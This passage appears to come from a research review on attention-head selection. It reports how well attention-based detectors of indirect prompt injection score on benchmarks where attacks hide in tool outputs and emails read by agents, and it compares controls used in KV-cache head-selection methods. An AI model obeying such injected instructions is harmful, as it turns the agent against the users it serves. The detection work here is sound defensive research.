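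Detection scores are AUROCs, the probability that the method rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across five models, the method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset benchmark. The selection mattered, since averaging all of Llama's heads scored 0.82 on deepset, compared with 0.99 for the chosen heads. A stricter rule that kept about one head scored 0.87.

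Hung and colleagues found that the same heads in Qwen2 showed the largest differences on the generated sentences and on both benchmarks, and concluded that the important heads don't depend on a particular dataset. However, none of these datasets involved a model working through a task with external tools.

#### The test with agents

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested this conclusion on models acting as agents. In AgentDojo, the attack is inside the long, structured output of a tool that the model uses for a banking or messaging task. InjecAgent also hides attacks in tool outputs, and LLMail-Inject hides them in emails.

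They also tried another classifier, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a positive or negative weight based on how well that head separates attacks from harmless inputs. The table gives the average AUROC over the same five models.

| Test | Attention Tracker, generated sentences | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, generated sentences | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
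| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Each column is labeled with the data Kawasaki and Lee used to choose or weight the heads. With the original proxy, Attention Tracker was close to chance on AgentDojo, although results ranged from 0.39 in Qwen2 to 0.83 in Gemma 2.

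A better proxy fixed the problem on InjecAgent but not on AgentDojo, where the selection rule also contributed to it. The rule accepts only heads that attend less to the instruction during an attack. On AgentDojo, about 42% of Qwen2's heads attended more to the instruction, so the rule discarded heads that could have helped detect attacks.

The weights also suggest that the informative heads on AgentDojo differ from those on the other datasets. In Qwen2, the cosine similarity between the AgentDojo weights and those from the other datasets was only 0.06 to 0.17, compared with 0.80 between two resamples of AgentDojo. Even so, AttnDA scored 0.81 to 0.86 on the other benchmarks when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on AgentDojo, but at most 0.65 on AgentDojo when they trained it on other datasets. AgentDojo, the realistic task, was the better proxy in this comparison, as real chat histories were for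 retrieval heads.

The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 (0.84 to 1.00) excludes Attention Tracker's 0.62. Both methods only read attention, so they can show that a head's attention helps to reveal an attack, but not that the head makes the model obey it.

### Useful heads and specific heads

A researcher who wants to explain retrieval needs to know whether the chosen heads are specific to it, which requires comparing them with random heads and with heads chosen in the same way on an unrelated task. An engineer who wants a smaller cache may not care whether the heads are specific to retrieval, provided that the tests resemble the model's eventual use.

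The table shows which of these comparisons each method has had.

| Method | Comparison with random heads | Comparison with heads from another task or dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DuoAttention | Not reported on LongBench | Ordinary text, tested only on passkeys and MMLU |
| RLKV | Yes | Passkeys |
| RetMask | Yes | No |
| CircuitLens | Yes, but not for the successful selection | No |
| Attention Tracker | No, but a comparison with all heads | Four benchmarks, in the 2026 evaluation |

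In RetMask, Llama gained 2.3 points with retrieval heads and 0.6 with random heads. The 1.7-point difference could arise because the retrieval heads perform retrieval or because they matter for most tasks. If heads chosen on sentiment classification gave a gain of 2.0 points, choosing heads with the needle test would account for only 0.3 points.

RLKV comes closest to comparing against an unrelated task, because the passkey heads come from a task that requires little reasoning. But Du and colleagues tested both lists only on reasoning, programming and knowledge questions. If restricting the mathematics heads also damaged passkey recall more than restricting the passkey heads did, the mathematics heads would be more important in general. If each list mattered more on its own kind of task, there would be much stronger evidence that reasoning and retrieval depend on different heads.
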